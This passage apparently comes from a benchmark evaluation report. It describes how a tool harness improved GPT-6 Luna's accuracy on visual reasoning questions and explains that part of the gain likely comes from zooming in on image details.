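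The harness improved the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on both measures when the model had enough reasoning effort. At the highest setting, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 57.1 to 63.5 per cent, and the share of questions solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 75.4 to 82.4 per cent. Some of this gain may come from better perception rather than better composition, because enlarging part of an image recovers details that the model loses when it processes the whole picture. The model also solved many of the new questions on only some of the eight attempts, so it could find a working sequence of steps but not repeat it reliably.
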